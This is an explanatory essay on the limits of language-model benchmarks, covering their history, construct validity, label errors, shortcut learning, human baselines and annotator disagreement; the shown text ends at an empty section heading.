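# The limits of benchmarks for language models, and the case for humanistic evaluation that keeps ambiguity

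## What is a benchmark, and how did it become the main measure of progress in language AI?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Most of its work now concerns language models, which learn to predict text and can therefore answer questions, hold a conversation or write a story. To find out whether a new system is better than an old one, researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is normally a single number, and since the late 1980s rising scores have gradually become the field's main evidence of progress.

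Some critics of this practice work in NLP and argue that a high score is a poor guide to whether a system understands language. Others study literature and culture, and object that a test with one correct answer per question can't accommodate poems and stories that have several defensible interpretations. To weigh either objection, readers need to know what goes into a score and why so many researchers came to depend on it.

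### From labelled items to a score

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, describes a benchmark as having three parts: a task, a dataset that represents the task, and a metric, usually some version of accuracy, that researchers try to raise. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) defines the task abstractly, as a language skill in a particular input and output format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. The benchmark tests that skill with one kind of text, one sample of examples and one scoring method. Bowman and Dahl concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the skill it is meant to measure. Testing specialists call how well a test does this its construct validity.

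For example, a model might be asked to decide whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a well-known dataset for this task, has about 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences, but five invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Sentence | Gold label | System's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny, beautifully acted film. | positive | positive | correct |
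| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | negative | correct |
| The jokes are tired and the plot is worse. | negative | negative | correct |
| I wanted to go straight back in. | positive | positive | correct |
| You have never seen anything like it. | positive | negative | wrong |

The gold label is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, and it usually comes from human annotators. The system matches it on four items out of five, so its accuracy is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The fifth sentence could be read as either praise or a warning. If the annotator had read it as a warning, the same answers would have scored 100%.

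Benchmark builders look for such trouble by asking several people to label the same items. Inter-annotator agreement is how often their labels match, corrected for chance. Suppose a second annotator agrees with the first on the first four sentences but marks the fifth negative. They agree on 80% of the items. Given how often each of them uses each label, they would agree on 48% by chance, so the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

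An accuracy of 80% means little on its own, so benchmark builders often report a human baseline, the score people reach on the same items. Many also keep a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score.

Free text is much harder to score than a choice between two labels. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem": people can word the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings match are the models being tested. Evaluators can restrict the possible answers until a simple program can check them, which is why multiple choice with a single gold label is so common. They can also pay experts to read the outputs, which is slow and expensive. The third option is a model judge, a language model that grades the output of language models or people, but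 it has biases of its own.

Even a multiple-choice score depends on how the test is set up as well as on the model. Biderman and colleagues gave several models the same science exam questions in two common prompt formats. Switching from one format to the other raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%.

### From speech contests to general exams

Until the 1980s, AI research in the United States had little formal evaluation. Its main funder, the military research agency now called DARPA, gave large grants to a few elite groups with few conditions. Koch and Peterson quote an official history in which programme managers, who often lacked the expertise to evaluate the work, judged it by how nervous the speaker was and how the other grantees reacted. Then commercial AI systems disappointed their buyers, and much of the funding disappeared.

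In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a speech recognition contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe a recording they had not seen, and the team whose system got the most words right would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from BBN Technologies. The statistical model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams competing, it won decisively.

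Counting correct words was a crude measure because it did not measure meaning or how much each word mattered in its sentence. The best single argument for benchmarks is still that this count settled a dispute that years of debate had not, contrary to the expectations of linguists who had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

The format, known as the Common Task Framework, spread from speech to translation, document search and computer vision. *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces the practice of "hill climbing" to this period. Researchers had once waited for infrequent evaluations, but because they now always had a test at hand, they could try a change, measure it and try another. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior NLP researchers remembered the earlier years as a time of "patient money" and high trust among a few institutions. One of them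 summed up DARPA under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics".

The modern language benchmark dates from 2018. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks, including judging grammaticality, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The test labels of four datasets were private, so entrants had to upload their systems' answers to a website, which ranked the systems by their average score across the nine tasks. This average mixed accuracies with correlation coefficients and weighted every task equally.

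Scores on GLUE rose very fast. The early language models GPT and BERT scored 72.8 and 80.2. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE appeared, the best system had reached 88.4, above the non-expert human baseline of 87.1. But on a separate set of sentence pairs that linguistically minded researchers had written to probe related skills in logic and word meaning, models still scored 0.42, while people averaged 0.80.

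SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, chosen from about thirty proposals. The selection rules show what this kind of testing leaves out. Each task needed an automatic metric that tracks human judgment well, which excluded some tasks in which a system writes text. From a dataset about how far a writer is committed to a claim, SuperGLUE kept only a subset with inter-annotator agreement above 80%. Items that divided readers tended to be removed before any model was tested on them. SuperGLUE lasted no longer than GLUE had. Systems reached about human level within a year or so, and by 2021 Bowman and Dahl judged all eight tasks effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the test to tell them apart.

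The next step was a general exam, MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and untrained online workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they call an educated guess. They explained that they made a test that is simple to score, rather than asking models to write, because generated text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

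Forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023, but the Chinchilla model scored 67.6% in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). MMLU is no longer useful for telling the leading models apart, but a survey in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that announcements of major models still included it, or its harder successor MMLU-Pro, as late as March 2026.

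Two other kinds of test are now used alongside exams. Preference rankings do not need gold labels. People compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for one, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into a ranking. Agent tests give a model a task with many steps, such as repairing a program, and check the outcome. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) tracks eight leading laboratories across 24 benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and safety, along with composite indices. Both newer formats widen what a test can cover, but they still usually produce a number used to rank models.

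### Why the method won, and what it cost

Koch and Peterson explain the success of benchmarks by contrasting two ways of judging science. Most fields use what they call "organic" evaluation, in which a claim gains acceptance slowly through peer review, citation and use, and scientists weigh its accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost together. "Formal" evaluation uses one standard, or very few, measured the same way for everybody. Benchmarks made predictive accuracy that standard. Researchers could then compare results from rival approaches, a program could judge them at little cost, and a funder with no technical training could see what the money had bought.

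Benchmarks helped researchers as well as their funders. An unknown team could prove itself on a public test without connections at a famous laboratory. Bowman and Dahl, who find serious faults in existing benchmarks, still warn that without a trusted metric, newcomers get discouraged and specialists can choose evaluations that hide their lack of progress.

Some evidence also suggests that the rankings were sound, at least in computer vision. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that defends the method, cites ImageNet, a photograph-labelling contest that drove the field in the 2010s. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era models on a deliberately different and noisier dataset, the models ranked in the same order. Absolute scores do not carry over between datasets in this way. A benchmark of that era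 could therefore show that one model was better than another, but it gave little support for a claim that a model had mastered 90% of a skill. The essay concedes that even rankings are less secure for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows what data a model was trained on, and because adding weak models to a benchmark that averages many tasks can change the order of the leaders.

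For Koch and Peterson, the drawback of benchmarking is an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with a handful of dominant organisations, one line of research and one standard of success. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop can give high yields at the expense of diversity. Their evidence comes from 45 interviews, archives and some 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. After 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, publications on neural networks rose sharply while work on other methods stayed flat. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to start from the current record-holder and improve it slightly. The surest way to do that was to train a larger model on more data, which favoured the richest companies. Other standards of success faded. Papers had once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of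 training examples, which showed which methods could learn from few examples, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots.

Benchmarks are only partly to blame for this. According to Koch and Peterson, the field used them for about 25 years while several families of method competed on fairly equal terms. The field narrowed only when graphics processors and very large datasets gave one family a lasting advantage. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks, which excelled at the one thing benchmarks measured and were so opaque that reviewers found it hard to judge them by anything else. Koch and Peterson do not say whether the field would have done better otherwise, and they consider the general question unanswerable.

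### An old complaint

NLP researchers have criticised their own tests for as long as they have had them. *Evaluation Revisited* (Dhar and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on problems of evaluation, published between 1981 and 2024, and sorts them under 22 concerns about data, metrics, hypotheses and reporting. The number published each year rose sharply after 2019. Of the 257 papers, 177 appeared between 1981 and 2021, or about four a year, and the other 80 appeared between 2022 and 2024, or about 27 a year. Because the field was also growing fast, these raw counts overstate how much more critical researchers became, though they probably did become more critical.

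Attention to these concerns has shifted as well as grown. The share of papers on reproducibility rose from 1.7% before 2022 to 15.0% after. Seven of the 22 concerns have had no papers in the last three years, including what Dhar and Søgaard call linguistic validity, the worry that standard metrics oversimplify complex judgments about language, including real ambiguity. The checklists that authors complete for two leading venues, ACL and NeurIPS, address only eight and six of the 22 concerns, respectively. Neither has an item on construct validity, the soundness of gold labels or leaderboards.

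### The attitude in dispute

Critics of benchmarks object to the beliefs that raising the score is the goal of research and that the score is all the evidence anyone needs of what a system can do. A researcher can use benchmarks every day without holding either belief, and hardly anyone in this literature wants to abolish them.

Few would defend the attitude in those words, and the Max Planck Institute essay lists the standard criticisms and comments, "All of this is true." But the attitude still shows in what people do. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. Antoine (2026), in *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks*, cites an estimate that about 0.1% of papers in the main NLP archive evaluate a system's effect in the real world, and that even those usually treat it as secondary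 to a metric. He also describes metrics that are no longer used for their original purpose. ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text, began as a test of short news summaries, but researchers now report it as evidence that a model's statements are factually correct. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, write of the field's "growing obsession" with tables of numbers.

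Companies also have a commercial motive for reporting benchmark results. "Evaluations are not just scorecards: they are advertisements," Biderman and colleagues write. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, which leaves few shared results to compare. Many tests in the popular category of general knowledge consisted mostly of science and mathematics, though they came with broad claims about knowledge or reasoning.

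*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts two cruder episodes. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models entered for different benchmarks. OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. It had funded the test's creation under an agreement to keep the partnership secret until the release. A company that chooses its tests in this way presumably expects its audience to treat a score as complete evidence, even though it does not do so itself.

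The habit also influences which questions researchers take up. Antoine observes that work is easier to justify in print when it can be scored against a reference, so researchers tend to reshape open-ended tasks until they can be scored that way, even when the format fits badly.

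## Does a high benchmark score show that a model understands language?

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, cite the announcement as a case of reading far too much into a test result. A more modest and more common conclusion from a high score is that the model understands language. Written out in full, the reasoning has six steps:

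1. The gold labels are correct, so the score is the share of items that the model really got right.
2. The model got them right by using the skill that the test targets.
3. It would do as well on another try, or if somebody reworded the items.
4. The items represent language understanding as a whole.
5. A model that matches the human score on them understands language as well as people do.
6. Performing like this amounts to understanding what words mean.

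A fault in any step weakens the conclusion, but some faults lower the score and others raise it. Wrong gold labels usually make a good model look worse than it is, while leaked test questions inflate a weak model's score.

Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for a sound benchmark, which apply mostly to the first four steps. A good score should reflect real skill across the full range of language the task involves. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. The test should be large and hard enough to detect any important difference between models. It should not reward harmful social biases, which a system can learn from stereotyped text and use to guess better. In 2021 they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria.

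### Step 1: the gold labels are correct

Some gold labels are plainly wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) cites a SuperGLUE item whose passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the gold label is "true". In another item, about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses marks on both items and may score lower than a system that has learned the dataset's quirks.

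Expert-level exams also contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Sixteen had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, so someone who solved all 99 problems would have scored about 84%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found wrong solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in every one. On the corrected sets, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. The published scores had substantially understated what such models can do, so these errors are a better reason to distrust low scores than high ones.

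### Step 2: the model used the skill that the test targets

Natural language inference is a standard task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Here is an invented item:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is walking her dog across a field. | Nobody is outside. | contradiction |

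The answer is still easy to guess when the premise is hidden. To build the best-known datasets for this task, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody" and "never" turn up unusually often in the contradictions.

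Suppose 80 of every 100 hypotheses containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction". A system that gives this answer whenever the word appears will be right on 80% of those items without comparing the hypothesis to the premise, while random guessing among three labels would be right on 33%. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a system learns a pattern that happens to predict the label instead of learning the skill being tested. Changing the premise to "Everyone in the village has gone indoors" exposes the shortcut, because the hypothesis now follows but the system still answers "contradiction".

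Real systems behaved like this. Tedeschi and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which models did surprisingly well on several inference datasets even though they saw only the hypothesis. BERT, the leading language model of the time, relied partly on how many words the two sentences shared. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) reports that BERT's accuracy fell well below chance on a dataset that researchers designed to defeat this strategy.

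A model can also score well because the answers were in its training data. Tedeschi and colleagues give the example of WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that the BART model had to answer from memory. BART's accuracy dropped from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

### Step 3: the model would do as well again

Exams for people rarely repeat a question in different words, because someone who can answer it once can usually answer it again. Language models are less dependable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how 21 models answer benchmark questions in their original wording and in other wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the median model scored 93.8%, but of the problems it solved in the original wording, it failed 18% in at least one other wording. Across the models, this figure ranged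 from 8% to 82%.

The median model could also solve at least one reworded version of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. A score from a single wording is therefore noisy, but these results don't suggest that the original wording systematically inflates scores.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* around consistency. The exam, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that people find easy. One pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each made up of a question and close variants of it.

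Of the eighteen models tested on the exam, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, which counts a family as solved only if the model answers correctly across repeated tries and across the variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve every family but did not do so consistently.

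Part of the fall from 97% to 86% would occur even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Consistency matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but the lower figure doesn't show that the models misunderstood what they read. The exam also largely tests visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped far less there than with text.

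Kelly and colleagues kept a question for Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had warned against reading much into absolute scores on tests made from models' mistakes. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same could be done to a careful human annotator, since people's reasonable judgments sometimes differ from the majority label. Humanity's First Exam is a much milder case, because Kelly and colleagues needed only one failure from one model and then wrote variants. Even so, its scores probably understate how often these models get easy questions right in general.

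### Step 4: the items represent language understanding as a whole

A model that reads every benchmark item properly and makes no mistakes has shown only that it can do those items. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as personality, which they can't observe directly, so they developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. If a test's construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

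Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can have this kind of validity for an ability as general as language understanding. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book, which promises to show everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a monster, walks through a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room for things you find on a wall. When he thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

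In their view, GLUE is a collection of rooms like these. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and file formats, rather than by a theory of what understanding consists of. The tasks did not explore pragmatics, the way context shapes what a speaker means, or properly test negation. They also mixed knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Raji and colleagues say adding more tasks would not help, just as adding rooms would not complete the museum.

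We can't tell whether a benchmark's items are a fair sample of language understanding, because nobody has a description of all the things people do when they understand language. Being finite is not enough to discredit a benchmark, since every exam is finite. A pollster can learn about millions of voters by questioning a thousand, but only because the pollster knows what population the thousand came from. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific, practical tasks and study broad abilities in other ways, such as using sets of items written to probe particular skills and closely analyzing a system's errors. Some humanities scholars have since taken up their argument.

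In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) try to define comprehension for one kind of text, the short story. They complain that test designers choose questions because current systems find them difficult, which they liken to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look hard. They propose first listing what a reader has to know about the story. Drawing on research about human readers, they settle on four kinds of question: where everything is, what happens when, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do.

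In their example, it is raining when a dog called Rover runs out of the door. He barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in. Anyone who follows this knows that Rover was in the yard between the two runs, that he barked before going in, and that it is still raining at the end. They could also explain why he went in: rain wets things outside but not inside, most dogs would rather be dry, and running into the house puts Rover inside. Exams written for people rarely test such facts because they are too obvious, so a system could pass the exams without this knowledge.

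Dunietz and colleagues present their list as a minimum. It leaves out a story's message and its resemblance to other stories, which a literary critic would probably want to discuss first. Bowman and Dahl thought the approach worth pursuing but doubted that anyone could find a suitable list for most language tasks, or make one thorough enough to turn into a dataset.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often the makers of benchmarks address these problems. The study started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and NLP conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened them down to 522. Human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the articles using a shared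 list of 21 questions, which covered the ability each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers made for it.

| What the article or its benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
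| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions the articles gave, 47.8% were for abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the articles used a widely accepted definition. Sampling was often casual too. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0%, some did. Such items may carry over features of their original purpose. For instance, exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles harder numbers.

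Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in almost every article. They offer a checklist of eight recommendations, including defining the ability precisely, checking for leaked questions and analysing errors. They apply it to GSM8K as an example and judge the benchmark a generally valid test of school maths. But models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of the original problems leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues also want people who treat the score as a measure of general logical reasoning to explain why, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

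These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. And it records what authors wrote, so a benchmark may be valid without a written justification or poor despite one. Still, nearly half of these benchmarks came with no argument connecting the score to the ability.

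### Step 5: matching the human score means understanding as well as people do

Claims of "superhuman" performance depend on the human scores used for comparison, which Tedeschi and colleagues found were often unreliable. By 2023 the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten parts of SuperGLUE. But on almost every part, the systems had answered the full test set and the people only a sample, in one case 3% of the items. Some human scores came from a majority vote among several annotators, and others were the average of individual results. One task paid annotators $3.60 an hour. On another, for which nobody reported the pay, annotators got 18.2% of a set of simple two-way judgments wrong, possibly because they were bored or hurried, or because the labels themselves were wrong.

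A model can also outscore people without reading any better than they do. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most English speakers in the United States would probably say no, but many pedants and some regulators have argued that it does. A human annotator gives an honest opinion, while a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn which answer annotators tend to give, and so match the gold label more often than any one of them.

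Tedeschi and colleagues said the evidence did not show whether people or machines were better, because nobody had compared them under fair conditions.

### Step 6: performing like this amounts to understanding

Even if all the other steps hold and a model can handle any text as competently as a person, Bender and Koller would deny that it understands language if it had learned from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker would like open. Understanding the expression means recovering that intent. Bender and Koller argue that a pure language model cannot learn this relation because its training data contain only form, the strings of words themselves.

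They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

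The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building her invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say things like that, and A is satisfied because she assumes that whoever wrote the words meant something by them. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

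The story supports a claim about what counts as meaning, but it also includes a prediction that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give practical advice when asked similar questions, presumably because people have written so much about bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

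Bowman accepts that the argument is sound on some common definitions of meaning, but points out that it implies little about behaviour. On Bender and Koller's definition, a translation system that used a rich internal model of the world to interpret every sentence would still be working without meaning if it had built that model from text. The argument also doesn't settle the case of models that learn from images as well as words, as leading models now do.

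The remaining dispute is mostly about how to use the word "understand". If understanding depends on how a system learned, no test score can establish it or rule it out. If it means using language competently, valid tests can provide evidence of it.

### Which criticisms have newer models overtaken?

Many claims by critics of benchmarks about what models can't do are out of date. Bowman gives an early example. In 2017 researchers added distracting text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test. BERT scored 64 on that version a year later, and XLNet scored 69 in 2019, but papers from 2020 still cited the original result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than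 the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. On a set of commonsense puzzles in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

He thought this habit was dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, so it may ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Understatement also makes it harder for governments and researchers to prepare for more capable models.

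Later developments have proved him right. In 2020 Dunietz wrote in *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal* (MIT Technology Review) that an NLP researcher could usually stump a leading reading-comprehension system within a few tries. In 2023 Tedeschi and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their analysis because its scores were still far from human level. By late 2026, as Kelly and colleagues note, AI had helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The best models were also answering nearly all of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam on the first try. It is no longer credible that these models only match surface patterns in a dataset or fail when a question departs from a familiar format.

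Shortcuts that depend on a single dataset are probably also a smaller problem than they were. The "nobody" trick worked because systems were trained on thousands of items written by the same group of annotators who wrote the test. Today's general models are often tested without such training, so leaked questions are probably a bigger problem.

This progress doesn't affect the objections about validity. If nobody has defined what a test measures, that remains unclear when scores rise from 80% to 98%. Better models don't make a convenient set of questions representative, correct wrong gold labels, or turn a few hurried annotators into a good human baseline. There is a strong case that current models are highly competent with language, but it rests on the great variety of things they can do, and hardly at all on any one benchmark score.

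### What can a benchmark score support?

Benchmarks may still put models in the right order even if their absolute scores are wrong. Moritz Hardt makes this defence in the Max Planck Institute essay on benchmarks, basing it on the stability of the ImageNet rankings. The physics questions with wrong answers show how it could work. Suppose one model can solve 90% of the 83 sound problems and another 80%, and neither ever matches a wrong reference answer. Their scores on all 99 would be about 75% and 67%, which are both too low but still put the better model first.

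The defence works only when a test's faults affect all the models similarly. If one developer has trained on leaked questions and another hasn't, the ranking may be wrong as well. Models that all score close to the maximum are also hard to rank. Bowman and Dahl calculate that a test needs a few thousand items to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors, one in twenty, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. On Humanity's First Exam, the difference between 96% and 98% is about eleven prompts.

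A correct ranking of models is useful only if it ranks them on something that matters to their users. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, checked this with four versions of Meta's chat model Llama 2, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They collected the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and sub-tests. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single requests and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair of replies on a seven-point scale.

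Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. This is encouraging for developers who want to know whether a new version is an improvement, because automatic tests are far cheaper than thousands of paid judgments. But it is weak evidence for anything broader, because the four models came from one family and differed mainly in size, and any two qualities that improve with size will correlate across such a group. Schaeffer and colleagues could also predict each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, but they caution against overinterpreting this result with so few models.

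Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to elicit dishonest or harmful replies were exceptions, and tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Either more capable models were easier to misuse, or the tests were poor. Another exception was "language assistance", which covered requests for help with wording, such as making a message to a neighbour about a parking space sound more friendly. Ratings for this category showed no correlation with most of the benchmarks.

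## What happens to a benchmark when readers disagree about the right answer?

Someone can correct a gold label that is plainly wrong, but it is less clear what to do when careful readers give different answers to the same item and none of them has misread it. Most benchmarks choose the answer by vote, then score every model as though the vote had been unanimous. A growing number of NLP researchers keep the minority answers and test models against those as well.

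### How a vote becomes a gold label

SNLI and MNLI are two of the best-known datasets for natural language inference. Each item is a pair of sentences, labeled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Five people label each test item, and the majority's choice becomes the gold label. Scoring uses only that label, so a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote, and the score doesn't depend on what the minority chose or who they were.

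Five votes are also too few to reliably show what most readers think. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label was entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, put the same item to 100 people, and 93 chose neutral, presumably because people also use headphones for other things.

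Suppose that 55% of readers would label an item entailment, 40% neutral and 5% contradiction. If a benchmark builder picks five of these readers at random, entailment gets a majority 59% of the time and neutral 32% of the time, while in the other 9% no label gets three votes. In nearly a third of cases, the benchmark would mark a model wrong for giving the label that most readers would choose.

Some benchmark builders remove the items that readers disagree about, as SuperGLUE did with one of its datasets. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the scores then give little evidence of how a model handles language that people read differently.

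### Why readers disagree

Sometimes an annotator makes a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an annotator who labelled two sentences about Jesuits in Asia as entailment, saying that both "suggest that the speaker does not understand", although neither has anything to do with understanding. The annotator later rejected this label.

In other cases the sentence is ambiguous. "John and Anna are married" may or may not mean that they are married to each other. Sometimes the context is missing. A caption that mentions a man holding a cup doesn't establish whether he is drinking coffee, so readers make different assumptions. Finally, readers can have different standards. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another may never find it so, though both understand the sentence.

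Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, excluding errors. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold.

The causes are hard to separate, since a single label can reflect several of them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from survey research and treats each label as an imperfect measurement. In its model, a label depends on what the annotator takes the item to mean, how ambiguous the item is, the annotator's general habits and passing conditions such as tiredness. When Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data, the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, while the amount of vocabulary the sentences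 shared made almost no difference. Annotators were also less likely to take back their own labels on ambiguous items. Both findings about ambiguity need some caution, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which may have produced part of the effect.

### Do more readers or more context settle it?

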